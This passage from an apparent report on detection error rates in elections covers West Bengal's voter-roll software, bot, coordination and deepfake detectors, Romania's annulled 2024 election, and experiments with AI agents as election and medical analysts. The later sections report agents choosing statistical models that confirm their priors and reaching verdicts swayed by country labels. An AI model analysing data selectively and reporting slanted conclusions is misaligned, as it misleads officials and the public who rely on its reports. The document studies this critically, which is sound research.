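|---|---|
| Voters flagged, mid-December 2025 | 13.1 million |
| Voters flagged, 2 January 2026 | about 9.5 million |
| Cases sent to judicial officers | about 6 million |
| Voters found not eligible | 2,716,393 |
| Appeals by excluded voters, September 2026 | 2,221,118 |
| Appeals of all kinds decided by 7 August 2026 | 82,782 |
| Decisions that left the voter on the roll | 75,443 |

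The number of flags first fell, by about 3.6 million, while the Commission was adjusting the software and letting local officials discount minor errors. The Commission did not publicly explain how those cases were resolved. It then added new filters, and by 24 January officials had prepared more than 15 million summonses for flagged and unmapped voters combined. About three million people had attended a hearing by then.

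Some 700 judicial officers from West Bengal and two nearby states handled the roughly six million disputed cases, according to The Pioneer's *SC directs ECI to increase strength of West Bengal SIR tribunals*. That is about 8,600 cases each. The officers found about 45% of the voters ineligible. The Commission removed about 6.3 million other entries, mainly as absent, moved, dead or duplicate, without sending them to the judicial officers.

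The Commission's own figures, given by Roy in *SIR did not affect electoral results*, show 2,221,118 appeals by excluded voters and 1,610,311 against the inclusion of others. If each appeal in the first group came from a different person whom the judicial officers had excluded, about 82% of those people appealed. Until September, few of them seemed to have done so. In August, a lawyer told the Supreme Court that excluded voters had filed only about 700,000 of the 3.8 million appeals. A petition before the Court had taken the same figure from a news report quoting a state official, according to Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR*. The Wire used that figure to calculate that 74% of the people excluded after adjudication had never appealed.

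### Limits on precision

If the judicial officers were right in every case and everyone else the software flagged was eligible, at most 2.7 million of the 13.1 million flags in December were correct, a precision of no more than 21%. The software would also have wrongly flagged about 14% of the state's eligible voters.

In Madhya Pradesh, the software flagged 41% of the electorate, which by itself limits its precision. If 1% of the voters there were ineligible and the software caught every one of them, only 2.4% of its flags would be correct.

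The appeals suggest the judicial officers also made many mistakes. Of the 82,782 appeal decisions by 7 August, 91% left the voter on the roll. If 91% of all 2.7 million exclusions were wrong, about 241,000 of the people excluded would be ineligible, and the precision of the December flags would be below 2%.

That extrapolation is shaky, because the tribunals had decided only 2.2% of the appeals and had not chosen them at random. People with good documents or a lawyer may have gone first. Lawyers for the petitioners put the success rate at 70% in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Seeks EC, Bengal Govt Response on Plea Over Voter Deletions*, and at about 93% in November, so the early decisions may not predict later ones. Results also varied between districts. In Birbhum and Paschim Medinipur, about 85% of decisions left the voter off the roll, while seven districts had no such decisions.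 In Murshidabad, which has the most appeals, the tribunals had decided 487.

Besides excluded voters who won their appeals, the 75,443 may also include registered voters whose inclusion somebody had challenged without success. The Wire warns that nobody can tell how many excluded voters got their registrations back until the authorities publish separate figures for the two groups.

However, the totals show that at most 7,339 excluded voters can have lost their appeals, because only that many decisions left a voter off the roll. Excluded voters had filed 58% of all appeals by September. If they also accounted for 58% of the decisions, the tribunals had heard about 48,000 of their appeals and allowed at least 85%. For the success rate to be below half, fewer than 14,700 of the 82,782 decisions could have concerned excluded voters. The published figures do not rule that out, but it would mean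 that more than four fifths of the decisions concerned challenges to other people's inclusion.

Even an exact success rate would apply only to people who appealed and whose cases the tribunals reached. People who did not appeal may be more likely to have been ineligible, but some may have been unable to manage the process. Voters had 15 days to file, and some did not know why they had lost their registrations. Firoza Bibi, a domestic worker in Kolkata who cannot read, needed someone to file for her. Her voter card spells her name "Firoja", and she has voted since the late 1980s.

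As with SAVE, the published figures do not give a detection rate.

### Muslim and tribal voters

The Commission published lists of 2,705,027 people excluded after adjudication. The Wire reports that 70.2% of the names on them are Muslim, judging by surname, while Muslims make up 23.6% of the state's electorate. On those figures, a Muslim voter was about 7.6 times as likely as a non-Muslim voter to lose their registration at this stage. The ratio is about 6.4 if the baseline is instead Muslims' 27% share of the population.

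Classifying people by surname is imprecise, since Hindus and Muslims in Bengal share some surnames, such as Mandal. But the classification would have to be wrong about more than a million names to explain the gap.

In Murshidabad, a Muslim-majority district, the disparity seems to have arisen before the cases reached the judicial officers, mainly because so many voters were already under suspicion. The officers excluded around 450,000 of the 1.1 million people whose cases they considered, Northeast Herald reports. That rate, 41%, was slightly below the rate for the whole state, but the district had about 18% of the state's adjudicated cases and only 7.5% of its voters in 2024.

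The Reporters' Collective found a similar pattern by comparing internal data on notices across the state and interviewing election officials. Murshidabad and Malda, another Muslim-majority district, had few unmapped voters at first but became hotspots once the software began checking for logical discrepancies. So did constituencies with large Muslim populations in Nadia district and Kolkata. Comparisons between places cannot show which residents the software flagged, but the trouble with "Md" and "Sk" (short for "Sheikh") suggests one way it could have flagged Muslims disproportionately.

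The evidence that the revision fell much more heavily on Muslims is strong, but it is less clear how much of that burden came from mistakes. The revision was also meant to find illegal migrants, and both Murshidabad and Malda border Bangladesh. If many ineligible voters lived there, even an accurate method would flag more people there. Comparing the outcomes of appeals by Muslim and other voters would help answer this, but by August the tribunals had decided only 1,958 of the nearly 1.28 million appeals from the two districts.

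Tribal voters from the Oraon community near the border with Jharkhand commonly spell one of their surnames "Xalxo" in English. The software converted the Bengali spelling into "Khalkho" and reported a mismatch. This would happen to anyone with that surname whose old entry was in Bengali, however carefully they had filled in the form. There is no count of how many tribal voters the software's errors affected.

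### The Commission's defence and the Supreme Court

The Commission told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that constituency officers signed each one after considering the case. Officers told The Reporters' Collective otherwise. Two said that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. Four people sharing that work over ten hours would have about half a minute for each notice. A senior official in the state said it was nearly impossible to pick out and discard notices at that volume.

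The Commission's better argument is that judicial officers, not software, decided who was eligible. A mistaken flag does little lasting harm if a careful hearing follows. But some voters say they never had a hearing. Md Shamim Akhtar, a retired air force wing commander with a passport and an entry on the 2002 roll, says in his appeal that he received no notice of a hearing before he lost his registration.

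The Commission also denies that the exclusions changed the election result. The Trinamool Congress, which governed West Bengal until the election, asked through its MP Derek O'Brien for new votes in 31 constituencies. The Commission replied that the law allows challenges to results only through election petitions, and that O'Brien had combined different kinds of deletion. It said that in four of the seats, the party lost by more votes than the number of people excluded after adjudication. It also listed 21 seats that the party won even though these exclusions exceeded its margin.

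The comparison answers the party's claim for the four seats if the other deletions were correct. The 21 victories show that the party could win seats despite many exclusions, but exclusions may still have made it lose others. Nobody knows how the excluded people would have voted.

While hearing these disputes, the Supreme Court declined to halt the revision before the election, but on 10 March 2026 it ordered the creation of appeal tribunals. In April a lawyer for the state asked the Court to have the tribunals give interim relief to people who appeared to have been wrongly excluded. The Court refused and also declined to set the tribunals a deadline, Bar and Bench reported. The state voted that month with almost all the appeals undecided.

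On 27 May the Court upheld the revision. The Commission later argued that this had settled the West Bengal case. At a hearing on 28 October, however, Justice Joymalya Bagchi said that the Bihar judgment had not decided every question, and that the Court had allowed "logical discrepancy" in West Bengal only as an interim arrangement, according to Roy in *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR*. The Court has therefore not decided whether the category is lawful. Jain (2026) reports in *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement* that the Court also asked how someone already on the 2003 roll could fall into it. Bagchi stressed that such oral remarks were not conclusive.

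By September the tribunals had decided 126,194 appeals, or about 1,000 a day since early August. At that pace, the appeals by excluded voters alone would take about six years. According to Roy's *West Bengal SIR*, on 23 November the Court ordered the tribunals to hear those appeals first and put off challenges to other people's inclusion. The Court also told the Commission to add tribunals, in consultation with the chief justice of the Calcutta High Court. It gave priority to appeals from Kolkata, which was due to hold municipal elections in December.

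## Detecting online manipulation

Errors are harder to confirm for social media accounts than for voters, who can produce a passport or an old voter card if software wrongly flags them. Outside researchers usually cannot find out who is behind an account flagged as fake, so they seldom learn whether the flag was right. Most error rates for online detection therefore come from test collections in which someone has labelled each account, image or video by other means.

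### Automated accounts

A bot is an account run by software. Bot detectors are classifiers trained on accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. They compare features such as the account's age, its ratio of followers to accounts followed, the hours it posts and the variety of its wording. The detector combines these into a score, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which an account counts as a bot. Botometer, which scored accounts on Twitter (now X), was the most popular bot detector in social science, and *Social Bots* (2023) uses it as a case study.

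In 2020, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested the bot-detection tool Botometer on about 4,100 accounts that they already knew to be bots or people. Its scores varied over the three months they recorded them and were less reliable in German than in English. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) recounts that even with cautious thresholds, the tool can class many people as bots and many bots as people.

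In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots and found no actual bots among them. They conclude that such studies had investigated only false positives, which a detector will produce even in a debate with no bots. Their inspection also relied on human judgement, and a well-made bot might have passed as a person, but it was up to the researchers who had reported bots to prove that the accounts were bots.

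### Coordinated accounts

Coordination detectors compare accounts with each other, because an operator can give every fake account a convincing profile but still needs the accounts to promote the same thing. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes the usual steps. The analyst picks an action, such as sharing a link or using a hashtag, and connects accounts that perform it at nearly the same time or in unusually similar ways. The analyst then removes the weaker connections and treats the tight clusters that remain as coordinated. Follower lists are often not enough, because members of a covert group can avoid following each other.

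As with shared birthdays on voter rolls, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. Among 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs, so if one unrelated pair in a million looks synchronised by chance, the method will produce about 50 false connections. Genuine supporters are a bigger problem than chance. Those watching the same debate share the same clip within minutes, and a party may openly ask its members to post at eight o'clock. Coordination is "inauthentic" only if the group means to deceive, and timing alone cannot establish that intent.

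Usable error rates are scarce. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025) attributes the difficulty of validation to a lack of ground truth, and finds that results depend strongly on the algorithm used to group accounts. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) uses labelled data from known influence campaigns and from fox8, a botnet that used ChatGPT. Its method measures how much an account's actions and content change from one period to the next. The paper compares this method with three existing coordination detectors using the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate. An F1 score depends on the mix of accounts in the test, so it does not give the share of ordinary users that a detector would wrongly flag.

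Language models have weakened the signals these detectors use most. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), most methods rely on identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or close timing. An operator can now have a model write a thousand differently worded posts that make the same point, and use a simple script to spread them over a day. Researchers found the fox8 botnet in 2023 because some of its accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals to answer, which a more careful operator would have filtered out.

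Detectors can look for similar meaning instead of identical text, but this is likely to raise more false alarms because genuine supporters also repeat a campaign's arguments. *TeleTwin* simulates Telegram channels during a crisis so that detectors can be tested where the truth is known. Error rates measured there will have the same limits as those from synthetic elections.

### Synthetic audio, images and video

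Deepfake detectors search for traces that generating or editing software leaves, such as unusual frequency patterns in an image or inconsistencies between video frames. Researchers often report a detector's performance as AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

Detectors score much lower on newer or more realistic material than on laboratory collections. Two video detectors tested in *DF26* (2026) had AUCs of 94.3% and 92.3% on an earlier benchmark, but 49.8% and 63.1% on videos from generators that were new to them. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) reports that detectors with scores of up to 99.6% on a standard laboratory set did far worse on clips from TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. Detection is no easier for audio, as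 open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of audio, images and video that circulated on social media. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy on the same collection, as *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises in its account of these results.

A detector used to issue alerts needs to catch fakes while rarely flagging genuine videos. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. The seven detectors in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) caught on average only 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the type of generator, even at a false positive rate of 5%. Flagging 5% of all videos at random would catch 5% of the fakes, so these detectors were barely better than chance, and sometimes worse.

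*Reality Perception Gap* gives two reasons why detectors of AI-generated video make mistakes. Platforms compress videos each time somebody reposts them, which erases the traces of generation. Imperfect cameras also add distortions that resemble those traces, so a detector could easily flag a genuine phone recording of trouble at a polling station as fake.

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political material that had circulated online, including genuine items that people had called fake. Hired annotators and experts on political deepfakes labelled 232 images and 173 videos. The study reports each tool's accuracy and the share of fakes it classified as real, and the counts below are calculated from those figures.

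| Tool | Material | Fakes detected | Genuine items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | Images | 188 of 199 (94%) | 4 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Images | 176 of 200 (88%) | 1 of 32 |
| Hive Moderation | Images | 163 of 200 (82%) | 1 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Videos | 117 of 141 (83%) | 19 of 32 |
| Hive Moderation | Videos | 48 of 141 (34%) | 3 of 32 |
| GPT-5 | Videos | 89 of 141 (63%) | 2 of 32 |

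The commercial tools did well on images, but on videos AI or Not flagged more than half of the genuine items and Hive Moderation missed two thirds of the fakes. (According to the paper's text, Hive's errors were mostly genuine videos labeled fake, but its accuracy figure is possible only if most of the errors were missed fakes.) Labeling every video fake would have been 82% accurate, better than any of the three commercial video tools. The best academic detectors had AUCs of about 75% on images and 74% on videos.

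The false positive rates are rough estimates because they are based on only 32 genuine items of each kind. Some of those items had already aroused suspicion, so ordinary footage may be easier to identify as genuine. But journalists and officials would most want to check disputed footage during a campaign.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist and pro-Russian independent, came first in Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with more than two million votes, almost 23% of the total. Polls four weeks earlier had put him below 1%, and one taken on 20–21 November put him at 10.6%. He declared no campaign spending and campaigned almost entirely online, mostly on TikTok, which has about nine million users in a country of 19 million people. These figures come from *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM,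 the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference.

On 4 December Romania's presidency published declassified intelligence notes. They described about 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 but had done very little until 11 November. The notes also described paid influencers and suggested that a foreign state was involved.

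Romania's Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Four days later it annulled the entire election, by a unanimous vote according to *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024). The court cited breaches of electoral law, including a lack of transparency about campaign funding, so the case against the election did not depend on a miscount.

Alerts about the campaign often merged the claims that the accounts were coordinated, that a particular state ran them, and that they changed votes. One news article, *France's cyber agency warns TikTok manipulation could again hit Romania's vote*, credited VIGINUM with uncovering a Russian operation that lifted Georgescu into first place. But in its report, VIGINUM calls the sponsor "unknown" and points out that a candidate's online exposure is not enough to explain votes.

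### Evidence of coordination

The evidence of coordination is strong, and the best of it comes from the organisers' messages rather than from statistics. Organisers used Telegram and Discord channels, some set up as early as September 2022, to hand out ready-made videos and instructions. They told members to edit the videos so that TikTok would treat them as original, and to post comments praising Georgescu under other candidates' videos. The edits defeated the search for copied content and required no AI. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) also traced the surge to a network of Telegram channels and put Georgescu's total TikTok views at 1.4 billion.

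More than a hundred influencers took part without knowing it. The advertising platform FameUp paid them to describe an ideal president without naming anyone, at about €78 for an account with 20,000 followers. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name.

It is less clear how many of the accounts were fake. TikTok told the Romanian authorities that it had seen "coordinated volunteers", and VSquare, an investigative outlet, describes a network of real users. According to the intelligence notes, the accounts used separate internet addresses, which made it impossible to tie them to one network. A skilled operator would give fake accounts separate addresses, but 25,000 real people would have them too.

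TikTok later reported a network of 27,199 fake accounts, which it moderated only after the vote. This network is close in size to the one of 25,000 in the intelligence notes, but it may not be the same one, because it mainly promoted the AUR party and supported Georgescu only "to a lesser extent".

### Evidence of who ran the campaign

Payments and technical records led investigators to several different people and organizations. Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian, gave at least $381,000 through TikTok's donation system to influencers who backed Georgescu. Prosecutors later charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery, according to VSquare. Other influencers received offers from FA Agency, which presented itself as a South African firm. VIGINUM found technical links between it, a gambling-marketing company with a Polish branch, and a Ukrainian advertising agency whose head had publicly supported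 Ukraine against Russia. The Romanian outlet Snoop reported in December 2024 that tax investigators had traced the payment for the "ideal president" videos to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party denied that it had meant to help Georgescu.

Accusations against Russia became more definite in 2025. In May, the French outlet Mediapart attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Romania Insider's *Romania reportedly holds hard evidence of Russian interference in 2024 presidential elections*. In September, Romania's prosecutor general called the annulled election the result of "a hybrid war orchestrated by Russia", according to the BBC's *Coup plot charges for former Romanian presidential candidate*. However, he was announcing charges over an alleged coup plot after the annulment, and VSquare notes that none of the six earlier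 charges against Georgescu concerned the TikTok campaign. The published evidence for Russian direction is much weaker than the evidence for coordination.

### Evidence of an effect on votes

Even if all 25,000 accounts had belonged to Georgescu voters, they would have supplied just over 1% of his votes, so any large effect must have come from persuading other people. The Romanian outlet Recorder showed that a few thousand fake accounts could quickly get an account recommended to real users, which is good evidence that the method makes an account more visible.

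Georgescu's TikTok following tripled in the two weeks before the vote while his support in polls rose, which is also consistent with the promoted videos persuading voters. But a candidate who gains support for other reasons also gains followers. Distinguishing these explanations would require records of which voters saw the videos and a comparison with similar voters who did not. None of the inquiries has published such a comparison.

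### The EU's case against TikTok

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. The case concerns manipulation of TikTok's recommendations and its policies on political advertising, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024). The Commission's announcement, reproduced in The Diplomat's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024), lists declassified Romanian intelligence among its grounds. VIGINUM also relied mainly on that intelligence and on other people's analyses, apart from its own work on the marketing firms. Neither the Commission nor VIGINUM therefore independently confirms what the Romanian services reported.

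Romania voted again in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred, and Nicușor Dan won. During the campaign, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* identified 323 TikTok accounts that impersonated candidates or parties. Impersonation is easier to check than coordination, because the candidate or party can say whether an account is theirs.

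In February 2026, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called TikTok "extremely cooperative" with the Commission's investigation into the platform over Romania's November 2024 presidential election (Reuters, *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says*, 2026). In September, Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs a European Parliament committee, urged the Commission to publish its results (Digi24, *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor*, 2026). The investigation was still open in October, nearly two years after it began, and TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Costache, *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024*, 2026).

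On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok, but it concerns "rabbit holes" of videos that may harm users' mental health, not elections (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). To reach a finding in the election case, the Commission would have to decide whether TikTok met its duties to assess and reduce risks, but not who ran the accounts or how many votes they changed. Regnier has said that the Commission's purpose is not to determine who should have won, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

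## Experiments with AI agents as election analysts

The detectors described so far apply a rule fixed before the data arrived, and even a trained classifier uses the same features and threshold on every case. An AI agent instead gets a question and a folder of files, writes its own code, reads the output and decides what to try next. It chooses which earlier election to compare with, which polling stations to leave out and which statistical model to report.

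Those choices can determine the conclusion. Suppose a president wins by 4.0 percentage points. On the same day, the president's party wins the legislative race by 3.2 points, and four years earlier it won the presidency by 4.3 points. An agent that compares the result with the legislative race finds an excess of 0.8 points, while one that compares it with the previous presidential election finds a shortfall of 0.3 points. Both comparisons are defensible. Human analysts have the same freedom, as John Lott's claims about 2020 showed, but they rarely run a hundred versions of an analysis in an afternoon, as an agent can.

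### Identical returns under three labels

In a 2026 experiment, researchers tested whether an agent's findings depend on which country the returns supposedly come from. They generated ten synthetic datasets, each covering about 12,000 to 16,000 reporting units in eight regions. The 59 columns included presidential results from four elections, legislative results from the last two, the make-up of the electorate and the share of ballots counted centrally. A second file broke down the latest count by counting channel and showed when each channel finished.

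The agents were told that candidate A had won and that candidate B's supporters alleged inflated totals in some centrally counted results. They had to estimate how far manipulation had raised A's margin, then say whether the increase exceeded 0.5 percentage points, answering yes or no and not "cannot determine". The true increase was about 0.9 points. With a million votes for the two candidates, switching 4,500 votes from B to A would raise the margin by 9,000 votes, or 0.9 points. An agent whose estimate was about 0.4 points too low would therefore wrongly answer no.

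Each dataset came in three versions with the same numbers, labelled as precincts in the United States, polling centres in Venezuela or polling units in "Country X". The researchers ran four agents (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol) five times on each version, for 50 runs per agent and label and 600 in total. The agents had no internet access.

The researchers also measured each agent's prior belief, meaning its view before it saw any data. They showed it two statements, for example that fraud benefited a candidate in the 2024 presidential election in Venezuela and that it did so in the United States, and asked which was more likely. Three pairs of countries, two orders, nine ways of asking and three phrasings gave 162 comparisons per agent. A Bradley–Terry model, often used to rank chess players from their games, turned the choices into a score θ for each statement:

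probability of choosing j over k = e^θⱼ ÷ (e^θⱼ + e^θₖ).

If Venezuela's score is 2 points higher than the United States' score, the agent picks Venezuela about 88% of the time. All four agents rated fraud most likely in Venezuela and least likely in the United States, with Country X in between. The scores measure how consistently an agent ranks the statements, not how probable it considers them. An agent that assigned probabilities of 90% and 80% could make the same choices as one that assigned 9% and 1%.

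The findings followed the same order. Agents reported more manipulation in votes labeled "Venezuela" than in identical votes labeled "United States". GPT-5.6 Sol was the steadiest, though its estimates and yes-or-no answers still shifted towards its prior to a limited extent.

Every dataset contained manipulation above the threshold, so a program that always answered "yes" would have had a perfect score. The agents detected the manipulation more often when the data were labeled "Venezuela" than when they were labeled "United States". The experiment therefore shows that an agent's detection rate can depend on a country's reputation, but it does not measure the false positive rate. That would require running the agents on unmanipulated returns with the same labels.

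The data were also synthetic, and the agents worked without a user who knew elections and might have questioned their choices before they reached a conclusion. It is also unclear why the label mattered. Most of Venezuela's opposition boycotted the real 2018 election, so an analyst who saw that year in the file would have good reason to distrust that election as a baseline. An agent that dropped it for that reason would be using knowledge of the country, as the Venice Commission's experts recommend, rather than looking for a result it expected.

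### Evidence of selective analysis from a medical task

The same researchers ran a medical version that separates these explanations better. The task was to determine whether an exposure raises the risk of throat cancer, using records of 20,000 synthetic patients. The exposure was labelled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "Exposure X", and it was harmful in one dataset and harmless in the other. In both, the right method was to adjust for characteristics patients had before the exposure. Also adjusting for later doctor's visits and medication hid the harm in the first dataset and could make the exposure look harmful in the second.

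Some agents used those later records where they produced the expected answer. An agent that thought the records belonged in a vaccine study would have used them in both sets of data. When the exposure was harmful, GLM-5.2 preferred a model with the later records in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs. When the exposure was harmless, it did so in no vaccine runs and 20% of alcohol runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed a smaller reversal. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the later records in 66% of vaccine runs and 6% of alcohol runs when the exposure was harmful, but never when it was harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred them.

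This resembles motivated reasoning, which *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes in humans as interpreting information to fit prior beliefs or the expectations of one's group. The election task had no matching dataset without fraud, so the researchers could not check for the same reversal, and the evidence of selective analysis is weaker for elections.

The harmless exposure also provides the false alarms that the election task could not. These are the shares of runs in which each agent wrongly concluded that the exposure caused cancer:

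| Agent | Vaccine | Exposure X | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 26% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18% | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 40% | 32% |

Three of the four agents raised more false alarms about the exposure they already suspected. If elections work the same way, an honest count would be more likely to trigger a false alert in a country with a bad reputation. In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers varied least between the alcohol and vaccine labels, but Claude Opus 4.8 made fewer mistakes under every label, so the most consistent agent was not the most accurate.

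Claude's average risk estimate was nearly the same under all three labels, but its verdicts differed. At least in this task, the label affected the agent's interpretation of its estimate more than the estimate itself. An election office that compared only the numerical estimates would have missed the difference in verdicts.

More precise instructions helped when the researchers reran the harmful version with GLM-5.2. They first added that the aim was to find the exposure's total causal effect, then also stated that the later visits and medication came after the exposure.

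| Instructions | Found harm, alcohol | Found harm, vaccine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 12% | 88 points |
| Aim stated | 100% | 28% | 72 points |
| Aim and timing stated | 100% | 46% | 54 points |

Even with both additions, the agent missed the harm in more than half of the vaccine runs. These instructions narrowed the agent's choices without removing them, and the researchers tested them on only one agent. An election office could go further by specifying the comparison race, the polling stations to include and the model before the agent sees any results, which would make the analysis close to an ordinary fixed test.

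### Whether using a prior is a fault

Using a prior is not a mistake in itself, since drawing the same conclusion from the same numbers everywhere would ignore the base rate of fraud. The agents in the experiment did not know the returns were synthetic, and the real 2024 elections in Venezuela and the United States do not deserve equal suspicion.

A strong prior can also protect the public. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots with common falsehoods about rigged machines and mass fraud. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently disputed them. A chatbot with no prior would have had to treat each claim as an open question.

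But the researchers had asked the agents to measure manipulation in a particular set of returns, and a user is likely to take the answer as new evidence. Suppose an official already thinks, because of the country's reputation, that fraud is four times as likely as an honest count, and the returns justify multiplying those odds by three, giving 12 to 1. If the agent started from the same suspicion, it will also report 12 to 1. An official who takes that report as new evidence and multiplies the original odds by 12 counts the country's reputation twice and reaches 48 to 1.

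The agents also did not have to report how much of their conclusion came from the prior. An agent could state separately how strongly the returns favour fraud and how likely fraud seemed beforehand, so that readers could substitute their own prior. This would not excuse choosing a model because of its result, because the stated strength of the evidence would then be wrong and readers could not correct it from the report alone.

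### Agents with assigned opinions

A user can also give an agent an opinion deliberately. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested the effect on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They used a short paragraph to tell some agents to hold one view and others to hold the opposite. They also told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously, and did not tell any of them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the hundred to report.

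On immigration, the average difference between the two camps' estimates was 72% of the difference an earlier study found between human researchers with opposing views. The two camps' results were almost the same after the first round. They moved apart as the agents decided what to try next, and further apart when the agents chose which model to report. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare, the gap shrank from 0.020 to 0.008, but the agents were still finding opposite effects where there were none.

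A reader of the final reports would have caught little of this. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses. Three human experts reviewed each analysis in a sample of 40, and a majority passed 31 of them. The experts often disagreed with one another, so a pass is not a strong endorsement, but analyses from the two camps passed the AI review at similar rates. One run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A campaign group could commission a hundred runs, covering some 10,000 models, for less than $200 and publish only the most alarming one. Readers could not correct for multiple testing without knowing about the other runs.

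*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), another study of immigration and social policy, reached a different result. Assigning an anti-immigration view to the agents Claude Code and Codex changed the methods they chose, but not their overall estimates or final verdicts. The weakest step was turning an estimate into a written conclusion, which matches Claude's behaviour with the harmless exposure. The studies may differ because Miao's agents had ten rounds to diverge, and the gap was negligible after the first.

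The design of the question also matters. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents had to say whether a hypothesis was "supported" or "not supported", and inconclusive evidence counted as "not supported". If the hypothesis is that fraud occurred, this rule resolves doubtful cases against the accusation. The election task asked for a definite answer without such a rule, so each agent had to decide how to treat inconclusive evidence.

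Miao and colleagues propose to use the agents' speed as a safeguard. Their "m-value" measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that somebody could reasonably have made of the same data. Many agents with different assigned opinions analyse the data, a reviewer removes the faulty models, and the m-value is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it).

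If 2% of the models produce fraud estimates at least as large as a published claim, m is 0.04. For the immigration question, 4,392 models remained after review, and the analysis cost about $100. Their estimates ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, and 71% were negative. The range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average margin of error of a single analysis, so the choice of method created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents.

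For election returns, such a check would quickly expose a claim that depends on one odd comparison, but not an error that most of the agents share. GLM-5.2 missed the vaccine's harm in 88% of its original runs, so a correct report would have been the unusual one. A true finding of fraud could also be the unusual one if the agents assume that the country's elections are honest.

### Use by campaigners and researchers

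People already ask language models to look for fraud. The Election Truth Alliance, the group behind the claims about Pennsylvania in 2024, says that readers put its reports into ChatGPT, Claude and other models and sent it the replies. The group then ran its own test, described in *Change One Label, Flip the Verdict* (Election Truth Alliance, 2026). It showed 45 models from 19 vendors three charts of precinct results from Georgia's 2024 presidential election, once with the state and year and once without. Most models changed their interpretation. They often called the pattern suspicious when the charts were unlabeled, but tended to attribute it to ordinary politics or demographics when they were given the state and year.

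The direction of the effect matches the experiment on synthetic returns, but the group's interpretation is doubtful because it treats the answer about the unlabelled chart as the unbiased one. The charts don't show whether either answer was right, and the group had picked ones on which any unusual clustering would stand out. Knowing the place helps an analyst judge whether ballot stuffing or strong support is the more likely cause, so removing the label removes useful information as well as a possible source of bias. The group also has an interest in explaining why chatbots dismiss its findings.

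Its practical advice is still sound. Users can ask the same question twice, changing only the label, and see whether the answer changes. This works better than asking the model whether it is biased, because the models' accounts of their own bias did not match their behavior.

Models that read ballots can also be deceived, so an agent working from scanned papers may start with false figures.

Researchers have given agents more closely defined work. In the Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science*, the political scientist Andy Hall describes how he repeated and extended his earlier study of voting by mail almost entirely with Claude Code. He first gave Claude the published paper, its data and its code, and asked for a plan. The original study had already settled the main comparison, and Hall could check the agent's work against the known results. Someone who asks an agent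 to search new election returns for fraud usually has no settled comparison to use and no known results to check against.

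## What error rates would be low enough

Whether a fixed test or an AI agent raises a flag, its precision depends on the same three numbers: the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate. An official who needs a certain precision q can rearrange the precision formula to find the highest false positive rate that still delivers it:

highest false positive rate = [b × d × (1 − q)] ÷ [(1 − b) × q].

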